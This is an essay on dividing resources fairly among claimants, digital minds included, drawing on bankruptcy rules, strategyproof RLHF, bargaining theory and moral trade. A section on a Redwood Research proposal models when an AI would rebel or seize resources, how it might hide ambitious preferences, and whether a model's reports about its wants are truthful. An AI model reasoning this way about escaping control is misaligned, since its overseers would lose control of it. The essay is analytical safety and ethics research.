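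All of this assumes that claims can be checked. A court can read Cleo's contract, but if her claim is only that she wants 1,000 units, there may be no evidence for or against it. She may also be telling the truth, in which case a penalty for lying won't affect her.

### Minds that can copy themselves

A rule that gives claimants more if they split into several is fairly safe among humans, apart from fraud, because nobody can really become nine people, but a digital mind with enough hardware could. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people might keep making digital minds until wages fell to the cost of running one more. Human wages could then be too low to live on, so people would need redistribution to survive, while the growing number of digital minds would make claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable".

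Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect societies would limit reproduction, since a few enthusiastic parents could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs, or the state might issue a fixed number of permits. And if people could duplicate themselves exactly, they might have to share their own vote with their copies, so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most clones. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if we would accept such rules for humans with these abilities, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

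In the example, it works best to make the nine Cleos share one claimant's place. Equal awards then gives them 40 units in total, and if they share one vote, Ana and Ben can still outvote them two to one.

A quota removes only some of the gain from multiplying. The first extra Cleo raises the Cleos' combined total from 40 units to 53.3, and the second raises it to 60.

A bond protects Ana and Ben only if it replaces the copies' claims on the common stock. If each copy needs 5 units, Cleo would have to set aside all 40 of her units as a bond to make eight copies. But if the copies can then claim equal shares of the estate, they bring in another 41.8 units, which is more than she set aside.

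Vote sharing raises a moral problem if the copies are separate people. Nine Cleos who share 40 units get 4.4 each while Ben gets 40, and that may seem worse after the Cleos have led separate lives for twenty years. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. They also extend their principle of equal moral status to beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Vote sharing seems hard to reconcile with that principle unless the reason for it would apply to anyone who could multiply at will.

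The agent would also need to know which minds had created which others. A mind that wanted more resources could change each of its copies slightly and present them all as unrelated. The agent couldn't reliably go by intent either, since some minds might make copies simply because they like having them around.

### Changing what you want

A claimant who can edit their own mind can also change their preferences to whatever the division rule favors. Under leximin, which helps the worst-off first, Cleo gets 40 units if each unit adds 1 to her satisfaction. If she alters herself so that each unit adds only 0.1, she gets 83.3, which more than doubles her satisfaction as measured by her original preferences. A fine for lying would not prevent this, because her new preferences are real.

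Claimants can also have an incentive to become easier to satisfy. When the agent puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 and there is a second person like Ben, Cleo gets nothing. If 59 units were enough to satisfy her, each unit would move her slightly further up her scale than it would move Ben or the second person up theirs, so she would get all 59.

Under a strategy-proof rule, claimants can't gain by changing their own preferences, at least when the set of claimants is fixed. The rule produces the same division whether Cleo adopts a new preference or falsely reports it. If the false report would never get her a division she likes better, adopting the preference can't either, judged by what she wanted before the change. Under the uniform rule, she would get at most 40 units however she changed her preferences.

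### Threats

In his summary of *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill warns of groups that alter themselves, or bind themselves in advance, so that they will produce things others consider bad unless those others hand over resources. In the Forethought essay's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she can extort resources from him by threatening to mistreat many animals. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably consider the world worse than if Alice had never existed, whereas trade leaves both people better off by their own standards.

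Suppose Cleo commits to destroying 60 of the 100 units unless she gets 70. If the agent refuses, total satisfaction can be at most 40. If it gives in, the total is 100, so an agent that maximizes the total after she has committed will give in. An agent known to refuse such threats does better, because Cleo would lose resources by carrying out the threat and so has no reason to make it. But this works only if Cleo learns about the policy before she commits. It also fails if she has edited herself to enjoy destroying things, since she would then do it even if it couldn't get her more units.

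The agent could go by people's original preferences, but it would then also ignore changes people made for ordinary reasons.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could wipe out most of the value of the future, if bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones or take far fewer resources to produce. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people who refuse on principle to make threats could lose most of what they have. It isn't obvious to them that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last. They haven't studied the problem in depth, and there is little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

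### Honest feedback in AI training

Developers already face a version of the exaggeration problem when they train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. Anyone who wants more influence can misstate their preferences or exaggerate how strong they are.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each labeler judges a fixed set of pairs of responses, and that a labeler's satisfaction with a response is a weighted sum of its features, where only the weights differ between labelers. The algorithm estimates these weights from the labelers' judgments and looks for the behavior with the highest average satisfaction.

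In one example, response A contains half a unit of each of two features, while B contains three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second. Labeler 1 then pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
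| Labeler 1, lying | 0 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if labeler 1 is honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if labeler 1 lies | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The lie switches the choice from A to B. Labeler 1 gains 0.25 and labeler 2 loses everything. In a similar example, the same lie also works against a method that maximizes the satisfaction of the worst-off labeler. In the worst case, one liar among any number of labelers can reduce average satisfaction almost to zero by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody but is plentiful in the response the liar slightly prefers.

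Making sure that no one can gain by lying can greatly reduce how well a system satisfies people overall. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, a method with this property (a strategyproof method) can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction, however much data it has. The proof treats labelers as voters and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By that theorem, if at least three outcomes are possible and the voting rule involves no chance, the only way to make lying useless is to follow the same voter every time. Suppose that voter slightly prefers X to Y, while everyone else loves Y and gets almost nothing from X. Choosing X produces a total satisfaction of about 1, when Y would have produced about k. With 100 labelers, the guarantee is at most 1 percent of the best achievable average, and randomized methods can't guarantee more.

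The researchers accept a small incentive to lie in their method. It estimates each labeler's weights and takes the median for each feature, then picks the behavior that does best under the least favorable weights consistent with the data. Exaggeration usually has little effect on a median. If three people put weights of 1, 2 and 9 on a feature, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the third person reports 900 instead.

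With k labelers, d features and n comparisons per labeler, the gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling n halves this limit. The shortfall from the best average is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and how well the comparisons cover the possible behaviors. Adding labelers reduces the first term but increases the second, so if their number doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

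These guarantees assume that the model can raise or lower each feature independently, which it can't do if, for example, a more thorough answer has to be longer. The median is also a poor substitute for the average when a few people care far more than everyone else. If two people give a feature a weight of 0 and a third gives it 9, the average is 3 but the median is 0. Using the median to limit the influence of people who exaggerate their preferences therefore also limits the influence of people whose preferences really are extreme.

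Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, go further and ignore the strength of preferences. For each query, every person votes for one of two responses, and more votes for a response never make it less likely. Nobody can exaggerate, because a vote doesn't record how strongly a person prefers a response. One version picks a person at random for each query and gives the response that person would choose. A single model can match the average results, exactly or as closely as desired, by answering randomly in the right proportions.

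Giving responses in proportion to how many people prefer them also works badly when a few people care intensely. If 99 people slightly prefer a response that would seriously harm the hundredth, the model gives that response 99 percent of the time. In theory, the loss in total satisfaction has no limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited for real judgments about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, because those disagreements didn't follow the worst-case pattern.

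Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels without recording who gave them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it approaches this kind of vote, and so becomes strategyproof, if labelers always pick the response they prefer and the training queries match the ones the model will face. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), by contrast, describes labelers who can gain by misreporting, because RLHF implicitly combines their answers like a Borda count, which scores each option by how many others it beats. The two probably disagree less than they seem to, because the proof is about a model that gives each response about as often as labelers chose it. If a model instead always gives the response with the highest score, a labeler can help their favorite by marking down its closest rival.

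The guarantees in both papers hold for a fixed set of labelers, so they don't protect against someone who signs up twice. If Ana and Ben have one account each and Cleo has nine, picking an account at random for each query lets Cleo decide about 82 percent of queries.

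## Can bargaining and trade satisfy both kinds of claimant?

The agent could look for a division that Ana, Ben and Cleo would all accept, instead of imposing one. Each would compare a proposed division with what they could get without an agreement, judging both by their own preferences. Bargaining theory therefore needs no common scale of satisfaction, and nobody has to prove an entitlement.

### The product of gains

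In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash imagined two rational people with equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences. They face a set of possible agreements and a disagreement point, which is what each gets if they fail to agree. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo get nothing if they fail to agree. Satisfying Ana and Ben first makes the product of the three people's gains 20 × 60 × 20 = 24,000. Giving Ana 20 units and Ben and Cleo 40 each makes it 32,000, the highest possible. Giving Cleo everything makes it zero, because Ana and Ben gain nothing. If Cleo gained 1,000 per unit, every product would be 1,000 times as large, so the same division would still give the highest product.

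Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out four conditions that only the Nash solution meets:

- **Pareto optimality:** no other agreement would make someone better off and nobody worse off.
- **Symmetry:** if the bargainers' situations are identical, they gain equally.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying someone's utility by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the agreement.
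- **Contraction independence:** if some agreements become impossible but the chosen one doesn't, the bargainers still choose it.

To see how the conditions work together, suppose Ana already has her 20 units, and Ben and Cleo are bargaining over the other 80. If Ben wanted every unit as much as Cleo does, their situations would be identical, so they would get 40 each. But Ben has enough at 60. That rules out only agreements where he gains more than 60, so by contraction independence they still get 40 each. If Cleo gained 1,000 utility per unit, scale invariance would let us divide her utility by 1,000 and repeat the argument.

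Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected contraction independence in 1975. Their solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain from any agreement that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. Those maximum gains are 20 for Ana, 60 for Ben and 100 for Cleo, or 180 in total. The estate covers 55.6 percent of that, so they get 11.1, 33.3 and 55.6 units, again regardless of Cleo's scale.

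The two solutions differ in whether Cleo's unmet hopes affect the division. Suppose she has room to store only 50 units. The Nash solution still gives 20, 40 and 40, because her 40 units still fit. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes to 15.4, 46.2 and 38.5, because the most she could get has halved.

Both solutions depend on the disagreement point. If Cleo could get 40 units without anyone's consent, the Nash solution would give Ana 20, Ben 20 and Cleo 60, so that each gains 20. Only Ben would get less because of Cleo's stronger position. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give Ana 8.6, Ben 25.7 and Cleo 65.7.

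Kıbrıs notes that a bargaining solution can be read either as a prediction of how people will settle or as advice from an arbitrator. In a prediction, Cleo's 40 units are simply a fact about her power. An agent trying to be fair has to decide whether she should benefit from that power.

### Old rules from new bargains

The divisions (20, 40, 40) and (11.1, 33.3, 55.6) both appeared earlier. In *The Bankruptcy Problem*, Dagan and Volij (1993) explain such coincidences by turning each bankruptcy problem into a bargaining problem and deriving old division rules from well-known bargaining solutions.

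Suppose that in the example Cleo claims at least 100 units, nobody can receive more than they claim, and everyone gets nothing without an agreement. The Nash solution then matches constrained equal awards, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution matches proportional division after truncation. Truncation needs no separate justification here, because no agreement could give Cleo more than 100 units.

Other ways of setting up the bargain lead to other rules. In *From Bargaining Solutions to Claims Rules*, Giménez-Gómez, Osório and Peris (2015) have claimants bargain over the proportion of each claim that is met, and derive constrained equal losses and the contested-garment rule from the Nash solution.

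Changing the disagreement point is enough to produce the Talmud's division of the garment. If each person is already guaranteed whatever the other concedes, the Nash solution splits the disputed half equally. A bargaining solution can therefore support several rules, and the agent still has to decide what people are entitled to before they start to bargain.

### The advantage of not having diminishing returns

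Ana and Ben each value every unit the same until they have enough. People whose returns diminish from the first unit do worse. If Cleo shares 100 units with someone whose utility is log(1 + x), the Nash solution gives that person about 23 units and Cleo about 77. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives that person about 27 and Cleo about 73.

An equal split doesn't maximize the product because one more unit would raise Cleo's gain by 2 percent and the other person's by only about 0.5 percent. Maximizing it means moving units to Cleo until one more unit would raise both gains by the same percentage. This still protects the other person better than maximizing the sum of utilities, which would give Cleo everything on the scales used here.

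| Units to share | Nash solution for the person with log(1 + x) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 163 | 16% |
| 1 million | about 81,000 | 8% |

In an example from Kıbrıs, a country that wants to join the European Union negotiates the tariff, between 0 and 1, that it will charge on EU goods in the meantime. If both sides' payoffs are linear, they settle on ½. If the country's payoff is instead the square root of the tariff, the rate falls to ⅓ under the Nash solution and 0.38 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that when two people bargain, under either solution, each does better if their opponent's returns diminish more sharply. Such an opponent is more averse to risk, and so has more to fear from a breakdown in the talks.

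The person with log(1 + x) could get 50 units by pretending to be like Cleo. Crawford and Varian showed in 1979 that when two people bargain over a single good under the Nash solution, each does best to claim that their returns diminish as little as possible, and they end up with equal shares. The uniform rule would give them 50 units each without anyone lying.

### When compromise is cheap

With only 100 units, anything Ben gains beyond 40 comes at Cleo's expense. With far more resources, a compromise can give both sides nearly everything they want. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for a future that humans share with super-beneficiaries:

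| Policy | Humans get | Super-beneficiaries get |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% |

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources between humans and digital minds that gain far more well-being from them: humans get everything (A), the digital minds get everything (B), or the digital minds get 99.99 percent and humans get 0.01 percent (C). For someone who wants the largest possible total of well-being, C is about 99.99 percent as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom think C may also be more than 90 percent as good as A from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds could make the world so rich that 0.01 percent would be many times what humanity has now.

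If the two sides instead had an even chance of getting everything, each could expect only half of what it wanted, so both should prefer C. Shulman and Bostrom add that people might choose C as a hedge against being wrong about morality, out of respect for other moral views, or to avoid a fight. They would also want any compromise to prevent the creation of extremely bad lives, which nearly every view opposes.

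The figure of 90 percent depends on how quickly the benefit of extra resources shrinks for humans. Someone with utility log(1 + x) would get 90 percent of the maximum from 0.01 percent of the resources only if the total were about 10⁴⁰ units. If the total were 10⁸ units, the same share would give them about half the maximum. For satiable people, a much smaller total is enough. Ana and Ben want 80 units between them, which is 0.01 percent of an estate of 800,000. The Nash solution for that estate gives them all 80 and leaves Cleo with 799,920.

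### Near and far

Compromise can require little sacrifice even when no one can ever have enough, provided people want different things. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Measured on each person's own scale, the total value of Bill's belongings rises from 12 to 24 and that of Jack's from 6 to 11, without any new goods.

A "stratified utopia" would apply the same idea to the whole universe. Ordinary values, such as raising children and spending time with friends, would get the resources near Earth. More exotic ones, such as creating as much happiness as possible, would get the distant galaxies. In a simple model, one side values the nearby resources 100 times as much as the distant ones, and the other side does the reverse. Let x be the share of nearby resources that goes to the exotic side and y its share of distant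 ones:

Ordinary side: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

Exotic side: x + 100y

If they split everything equally, each side scores 50.5 out of a possible 101. If each takes all of what it values more, both score 100. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both select this trade when the equal split is the disagreement point. Both sides have linear preferences, so the gain comes entirely from their different tastes. With more similar tastes, trade helps less:

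| How much more each side values its favorite resource | Equal split | After trade |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% of the maximum | 50% |
| 2 times | 50% | 67% |
| 10 times | 50% | 91% |
| 100 times | 50% | 99% |

The essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill describes a similar deal in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get every other galaxy we can reach. It also lists differences that make trade possible, such as how much people care about having resources soon and how willing they are to accept a galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

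People can sometimes use the same resources to satisfy two views at once. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Suppose this society gives each group 90 percent of what it could have achieved with all the resources. An equal split would give each only 50 percent.

### Trading across moral views

Trades of this kind can happen on a much smaller scale. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) discusses exchanges that are possible because people's moral views differ. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, while Paul cares about global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they consider much more important.

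Even people with directly opposed goals can trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which they both like. This works even if both would always want another $1,000 for their own cause. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each values the original two donations as much as $500 for their own campaign. They should still trade as long as each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

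In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match Republican and Democratic donations in this way and send the money to charity. It closed before any trades took place. Ord thinks this was probably because of unresolved legal questions about political donations.

Moral trade requires two kinds of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul has given up meat, and also that he wouldn't have done so without the deal. Contracts and deposits can help with the first but not the second. The possibility of payment may also encourage bad behavior, since someone could start eating meat hoping a vegetarian will pay them to stop. And a trade that both parties welcome may make the world worse by the standards of people who had no part in it. Ord thinks these problems are unlikely to outweigh the benefits.

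### Shares in proportion to belief

Trade needs a starting point, and Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant propose one in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. If the person thinks a theory has a 30 percent chance of being right, an imaginary representative of that theory receives 30 percent of the person's resources. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make deals with one another. The disagreement point is what would happen if each spent its own share, and the Nash solution determines the deal.

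In one case, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which wants more happy people, and anti-natalism, which considers it wrong to create anyone. Half her savings would go to a fertility program and half to contraception, and the two would cancel out. Both theories see some value in the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues score the options as follows, where f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria:

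Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Splitting the money between fertility and contraception scores 0 on both theories, while giving it all to the malaria charity scores 3 on both. The Nash solution therefore gives everything to the malaria charity, although neither theory ranks that option first.

A theory can't dominate the decision just because its stakes are enormous, since multiplying all its values by a million changes neither its share nor the deal. If Jane thinks a religion has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, it controls a millionth of her money, even if it teaches that souls are at stake.

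An agent could give Ana, Ben and Cleo equal shares in the same way. Each would start with 33.3 units, which is 13.3 more than Ana can use. If she divides her spare units equally between Ben and Cleo, the result is again 20, 40 and 40. But she has no reason to, because they have nothing she wants in return. Kaczmarek and colleagues treat either choice as acceptable when a representative is indifferent, so the agent would need a further rule here against leaving units unused.

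How much people gain from bargaining also depends on which decisions they settle together. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund extinction prevention or support for the homeless. She is equally torn between a utilitarian theory, on which the charity decision matters much more, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing decision matters much more. Suppose that following a theory scores 10 points by its standards on the decision that matters more and 1 point on the other. If Jenny flips a coin for each decision, her expected score is 5.5 on each theory. If she considers the decisions together, a bargain between the theories would have her follow each one on the decision that matters more to it, scoring 10 on both.

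Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any choice of which decisions to combine seems arbitrary unless it covers a whole lifetime. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny should consider whatever plans she can decide on now. This is a natural limit for a person, but it would restrict an AI system less if the system could plan for thousands of decisions at once.

### Where the gains run out

If two linear claimants want the same resource for different purposes, trade does not help them. Two Cleos sharing 100 units would get 50 each, and neither could get more without the other getting less. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with similar values may therefore gain less from trade than people with very different ones. Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, so they compete for the same resources. Either could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who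 mostly cares about the environment.

Even if a small share of resources satisfies everyone else, linear claimants must still compete with one another for the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in a thousand has a particular kind of altruistic preference, such people might make up about one in a hundred of those with roughly linear preferences. That is ten times their share of the whole population, but the other 99 percent of the group would still want something else.

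Contested places raise a similar problem. If two religions each want their own temple on the same hill, a distant galaxy is no substitute. Ord suggests that when two people can't divide a project, they could flip a coin or have the winner compensate the loser. But if the hill is sacred, the religions might not accept either option.

Satisfying a satiable claimant can require others to give up a great deal if the claimant has preferences about what they do. Suppose there are 800,000 units and Ana still needs only 20, but she dislikes Cleo's project, and each unit Cleo uses lowers Ana's utility by 0.001. If everyone gets nothing without an agreement, Ana will reject any deal that gives Cleo more than 20,000 units. The Nash solution gives Cleo 10,000 and leaves nearly 790,000 unused. Cleo can't compensate Ana, because Ana already has everything else she wants. Voting can produce the opposite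 problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority could ban something a minority values highly, even if the majority cares little about it.

The timing of a bargain also matters, partly because people's wants change as they get richer. Suppose someone cares a lot about the first 20 units and very slightly about the rest, with utility min(x, 20) + 0.001x. If this person and Cleo bargain over 100 units with nothing to fall back on, the Nash solution gives them 20 and 80. But if the person already has 20 units and the two bargain over the other 80, they get 40 each, for totals of 60 and 40. The Nash solution doesn't depend on the scale of each person's utility, so a very weak wish for more counts as much as Cleo's strong one. A deal reached before people's basic wants are met would therefore leave much more for claimants like Cleo than one reached afterward.

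### Keeping the bargain

Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future that is good for both humans and digital minds than to stop one side from later overriding the other's interests. Under their compromise, humans keep 0.01 percent of the resources and share the world with digital minds that outnumber them and think faster.

Ana and Ben's small share at least makes breaking the deal less tempting for Cleo. She has 800,000 units and could gain only 80 more by taking everything from them. If the attempt carried more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing all she had, she would do better to keep her word. But if she became so powerful that there was no risk, she would gain by breaking the deal, since she values her last 80 units as much as her first.

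Moral conviction doesn't necessarily make people keep their deals. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, which judge actions by their results, someone should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and their reputation wouldn't suffer. A person who thinks breaking promises is always wrong is a safer partner. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about enforcement, because very advanced AI might make contracts that nobody can break. They worry more about threats, which could take away much of what people gain from trade.

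Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority are well off and want to uphold the arrangement, including when they design later generations. They compare the cost of supporting humans to what societies already spend on the elderly, people with disabilities, white rhinos and the British royal family. Still, there may be something wrong with designing minds to consent. Many people would object to genetically engineering children to accept their parents' property rights, even if the children grew up happy with the result.

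### Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences

Some AI developers may soon face a smaller version of this bargain with their own systems. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, starts with the concern that training may give an AI preferences nobody intended. Some of these would take few resources to satisfy. For example, if an AI wants high scores for its work, developers could record a high score without changing the model that people use.

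The proposal is to give an AI such things as long as developers don't catch it behaving dangerously. The proposal compares these preferences to hunger, which doesn't make someone a bad person, although nearly anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat. A satisfied AI would have less to gain from escaping human control and more to lose if developers caught it trying. It might be more willing to reveal what it wants. It might also do better work on problems where people can't easily check the results, because it would no longer need to worry about its score. And if AI systems have interests that matter morally, developers may owe them something anyway.

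To find out how much is enough, developers would offer the AI a choice:

- a guaranteed payment, possibly with a bonus for good work
- a high chance, such as 99 percent, of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise a neutral outcome

They would adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI was roughly indifferent, repeat this for different tasks, and then keep paying that amount while the AI appeared to cooperate. Utility numbers get their meaning from the same method. If the neutral outcome has a utility of 0 and the AI's favorite cheap outcome has a utility of 1, the payment has a utility of 0.99.

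An AI that wanted only things requiring few resources would then rebel only if it thought its chance of success was higher than 0.99 times the chance that developers would keep their word. That threshold would be 99 percent if it fully trusted them, and 49.5 percent if it thought they were as likely as not to keep their word. Developers therefore have to keep their promises even in experiments, and an AI might still doubt them because they have so much control over what it believes.

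Finding out what an AI wants may be harder than providing it. In an informal test with two conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having preferences of this kind. It reluctantly accepted an offer of a charitable donation in one conversation and declined to choose in the other. Redwood Research is unsure how far to believe such answers, since an AI may think developers would disapprove of the truth. Some preferences also don't suit repeated experiments. If an AI wants developers to store a permanent copy of it, they will either do so or not, so they can't honestly offer a different outcome in each experiment.

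The main objection is that an AI may have ambitious preferences as well as ones that take few resources to satisfy. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90 percent easy to satisfy and 10 percent ambitious and harmful. Once the easy ones are satisfied, the ambitious ones guide nearly everything it does, although it would still be reluctant to risk its payments. Similarly, feeding a population that hates its government may give people more time to organize a rebellion.

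The test might not detect this, because it offers only small rewards. In experiments with up to 20 units, an AI with the utility function min(x, 20) + 0.001x would behave almost exactly like one that never wants more than 20. But it would give up a guaranteed 20 units and rebel if it had more than about a 2 percent chance of seizing a million.

Redwood Research accepts that the approach can't keep a vastly more powerful AI under human control unless that AI mostly shares its developers' aims. It thinks the case for the payments is strongest with earlier systems that can't yet take over but could help with safety research, provided developers have other evidence that these systems aren't hiding larger ambitions.

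## When is it arbitrary to limit a preference?

If Ana, Ben and Cleo can't agree on a deal, the agent has to choose a division for them. Several of the rules described so far would give Cleo 40 of the 100 units, although she could use all 100. Scarcity explains why somebody has to get less than they could use, but not why it should be Cleo, or why her limit should be 40.

Since the 1970s, philosophers have offered various reasons for giving people less than they want, mostly with expensive tastes in mind. An expensive taste isn't necessarily insatiable, so some of these arguments fit Cleo better than others.

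### Food and monuments

In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) compared two kinds of standard for deciding whose claim is more urgent. A subjective standard depends only on the preferences of the people affected, while an objective one also depends on something else. Scanlon argued that subjective standards conflict sharply with our intuitions. Suppose someone would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. His claim on strangers for help with the monument isn't as strong as a claim for help getting enough to eat, even if both would require the same sacrifice from them.

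This argument has two premises. The strength of a claim on strangers depends on which interest is at stake, and how much a person cares about an interest doesn't determine how urgent it is. If both are true, Cleo can't get a larger share just by wanting it more than Ben does.

It is hard to say what makes an interest urgent, though. Scanlon thought we seem to use an objective standard, but found the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular. For example, it would be circular to say that food is urgent because people have strong claims to it, and then say that those claims are strong because food is urgent.

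G. A. Cohen's *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) examines Scanlon's idea that an interest people can take up by choice is peripheral from an objective point of view, however much it matters to them, because they might never have had it. Religion seems to be a counterexample, because many people have none, yet we treat believers' claims to be left alone as urgent. Scanlon suggested that religion or something like it is central to everyone's life, but Cohen couldn't find anything relevantly similar in every life.

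Scanlon's argument favors Ana if her 20 units would buy food and Cleo's would buy a monument. It doesn't help the agent choose if all three claimants want computing time for hobbies. It also concerns how much help people should get, not how they may use it. If the agent gave the builder the price of a decent diet and he spent it on stone, Ana would be no worse off than if he had bought food.

### Living within a fair share

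Rawls argued that people should fit their wants to their share, not the other way around. In *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he imagined one person who is content with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. On the same income, the second person is less satisfied. Rawls thought this gave them no claim to a higher income, for three reasons:

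- People have some part in forming their aims, and can revise them in light of what they can expect to have.
- A just division needs a standard that everyone can see and apply, and people with different aims won't agree on how to compare their happiness.
- People with cheaper tastes have presumably adjusted to the income they expected, so it would be unfair to give them less because someone else lacked foresight or self-discipline.

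Rawls's standard was a person's share of primary goods, which people need whatever their aims are. These include basic liberties, a free choice of occupation, income and wealth. He held that society is responsible for giving everyone a fair share and individuals are responsible for living within it, so even an intense desire isn't a reason to give someone more. Rawls compared this to religious toleration, which gives no weight to how strongly people object to someone else's religion.

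Harsanyi took the opposite view in the same book. He thought that intense desires should get higher priority and that one sign of intensity is a willingness to take large risks. If someone risked their life to escape a government that had barred them from university, we can be fairly sure that education matters a great deal to them.

This sign is less reliable when people's returns diminish at different rates. Cleo would give up a guaranteed 20 units for a one-in-four chance of 100. Someone with the utility function log(1 + x) would refuse, even if they felt ten times as strongly about every unit. An agent that gave priority to risk-takers would therefore tend to favor linear preferences.

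Cohen thought Rawls's first reason was hard to reconcile with Rawls's view of effort. Rawls doubted that society could reward people for working hard, because natural ability affects how hard they try and nobody can measure how much. Cohen asked why people who are partly responsible for their effort should get no reward for it, while people who are partly responsible for their expensive tastes should pay the full cost.

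Some claimants may have no responsibility for their aims. If developers built an AI system with a goal it can't revise, it would be odd to blame the system for a lack of foresight. Ana and Ben would still need a public standard, however, because they would have no agreed way to compare their satisfaction with the system's.

### Plovers' eggs and photography

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, imagined a wealthy man writing his will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, and a third is a poet with humble needs. If he wants them to have equal welfare, he has to leave extra money to both the blind child and the playboy. Most people would accept giving extra to the blind child but not to the playboy. Dworkin concluded that equality should apply to resources instead of welfare, with disabilities counting as a lack of resources.

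Dworkin's character Jack closely resembles Cleo. He has the same resources as Jill, but he has grand ambitions and will always regret not having more. Dworkin argued that only reasonable regret matters, and that people can reasonably regret lacking only the resources they were entitled to. So we have to know what a fair share is before we can tell whether Jack's regret is reasonable. Likewise, we can't conclude from Cleo's dissatisfaction with 40 units that 40 is too few.

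Dworkin's test for equal resources is that nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own. Giving Ana 20 units, Ben 60 and Cleo 20 fails this test, because Cleo would rather have Ben's share. Giving each of them 33.3 passes but wastes 13.3 units, because Ana can use only 20. The only division that passes without waste is 20 for Ana and 40 each for Ben and Cleo.

Cohen thought this test was unfair to people who are stuck with expensive tastes. In his example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul can't help hating fishing, and he loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul doesn't envy Fred's resources, because he could afford to fish too, but his life is much less pleasant. Cohen would subsidize Paul's photography but not the tastes of Louis, a character of Dworkin's who deliberately taught himself to need plovers' eggs and old claret.

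The philosopher Richard Arneson had proposed a similar idea, equal opportunity for welfare, under which people are held responsible for low welfare only if it results from their own choices. Cohen thought this left out people such as Tiny Tim, who is cheerful but can't walk. In Cohen's view, Tiny Tim should get a wheelchair even though he has plenty of opportunity to be happy. Cohen therefore proposed "equal access to advantage", which covers both resources and welfare.

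| What the agent equalizes | Extra for Louis? | Extra for Paul? | Wheelchair for Tiny Tim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resources (Dworkin) | No | No | Yes |
| Opportunity for welfare (Arneson) | No | Yes | No |
| Access to advantage (Cohen) | No | Yes | Yes |

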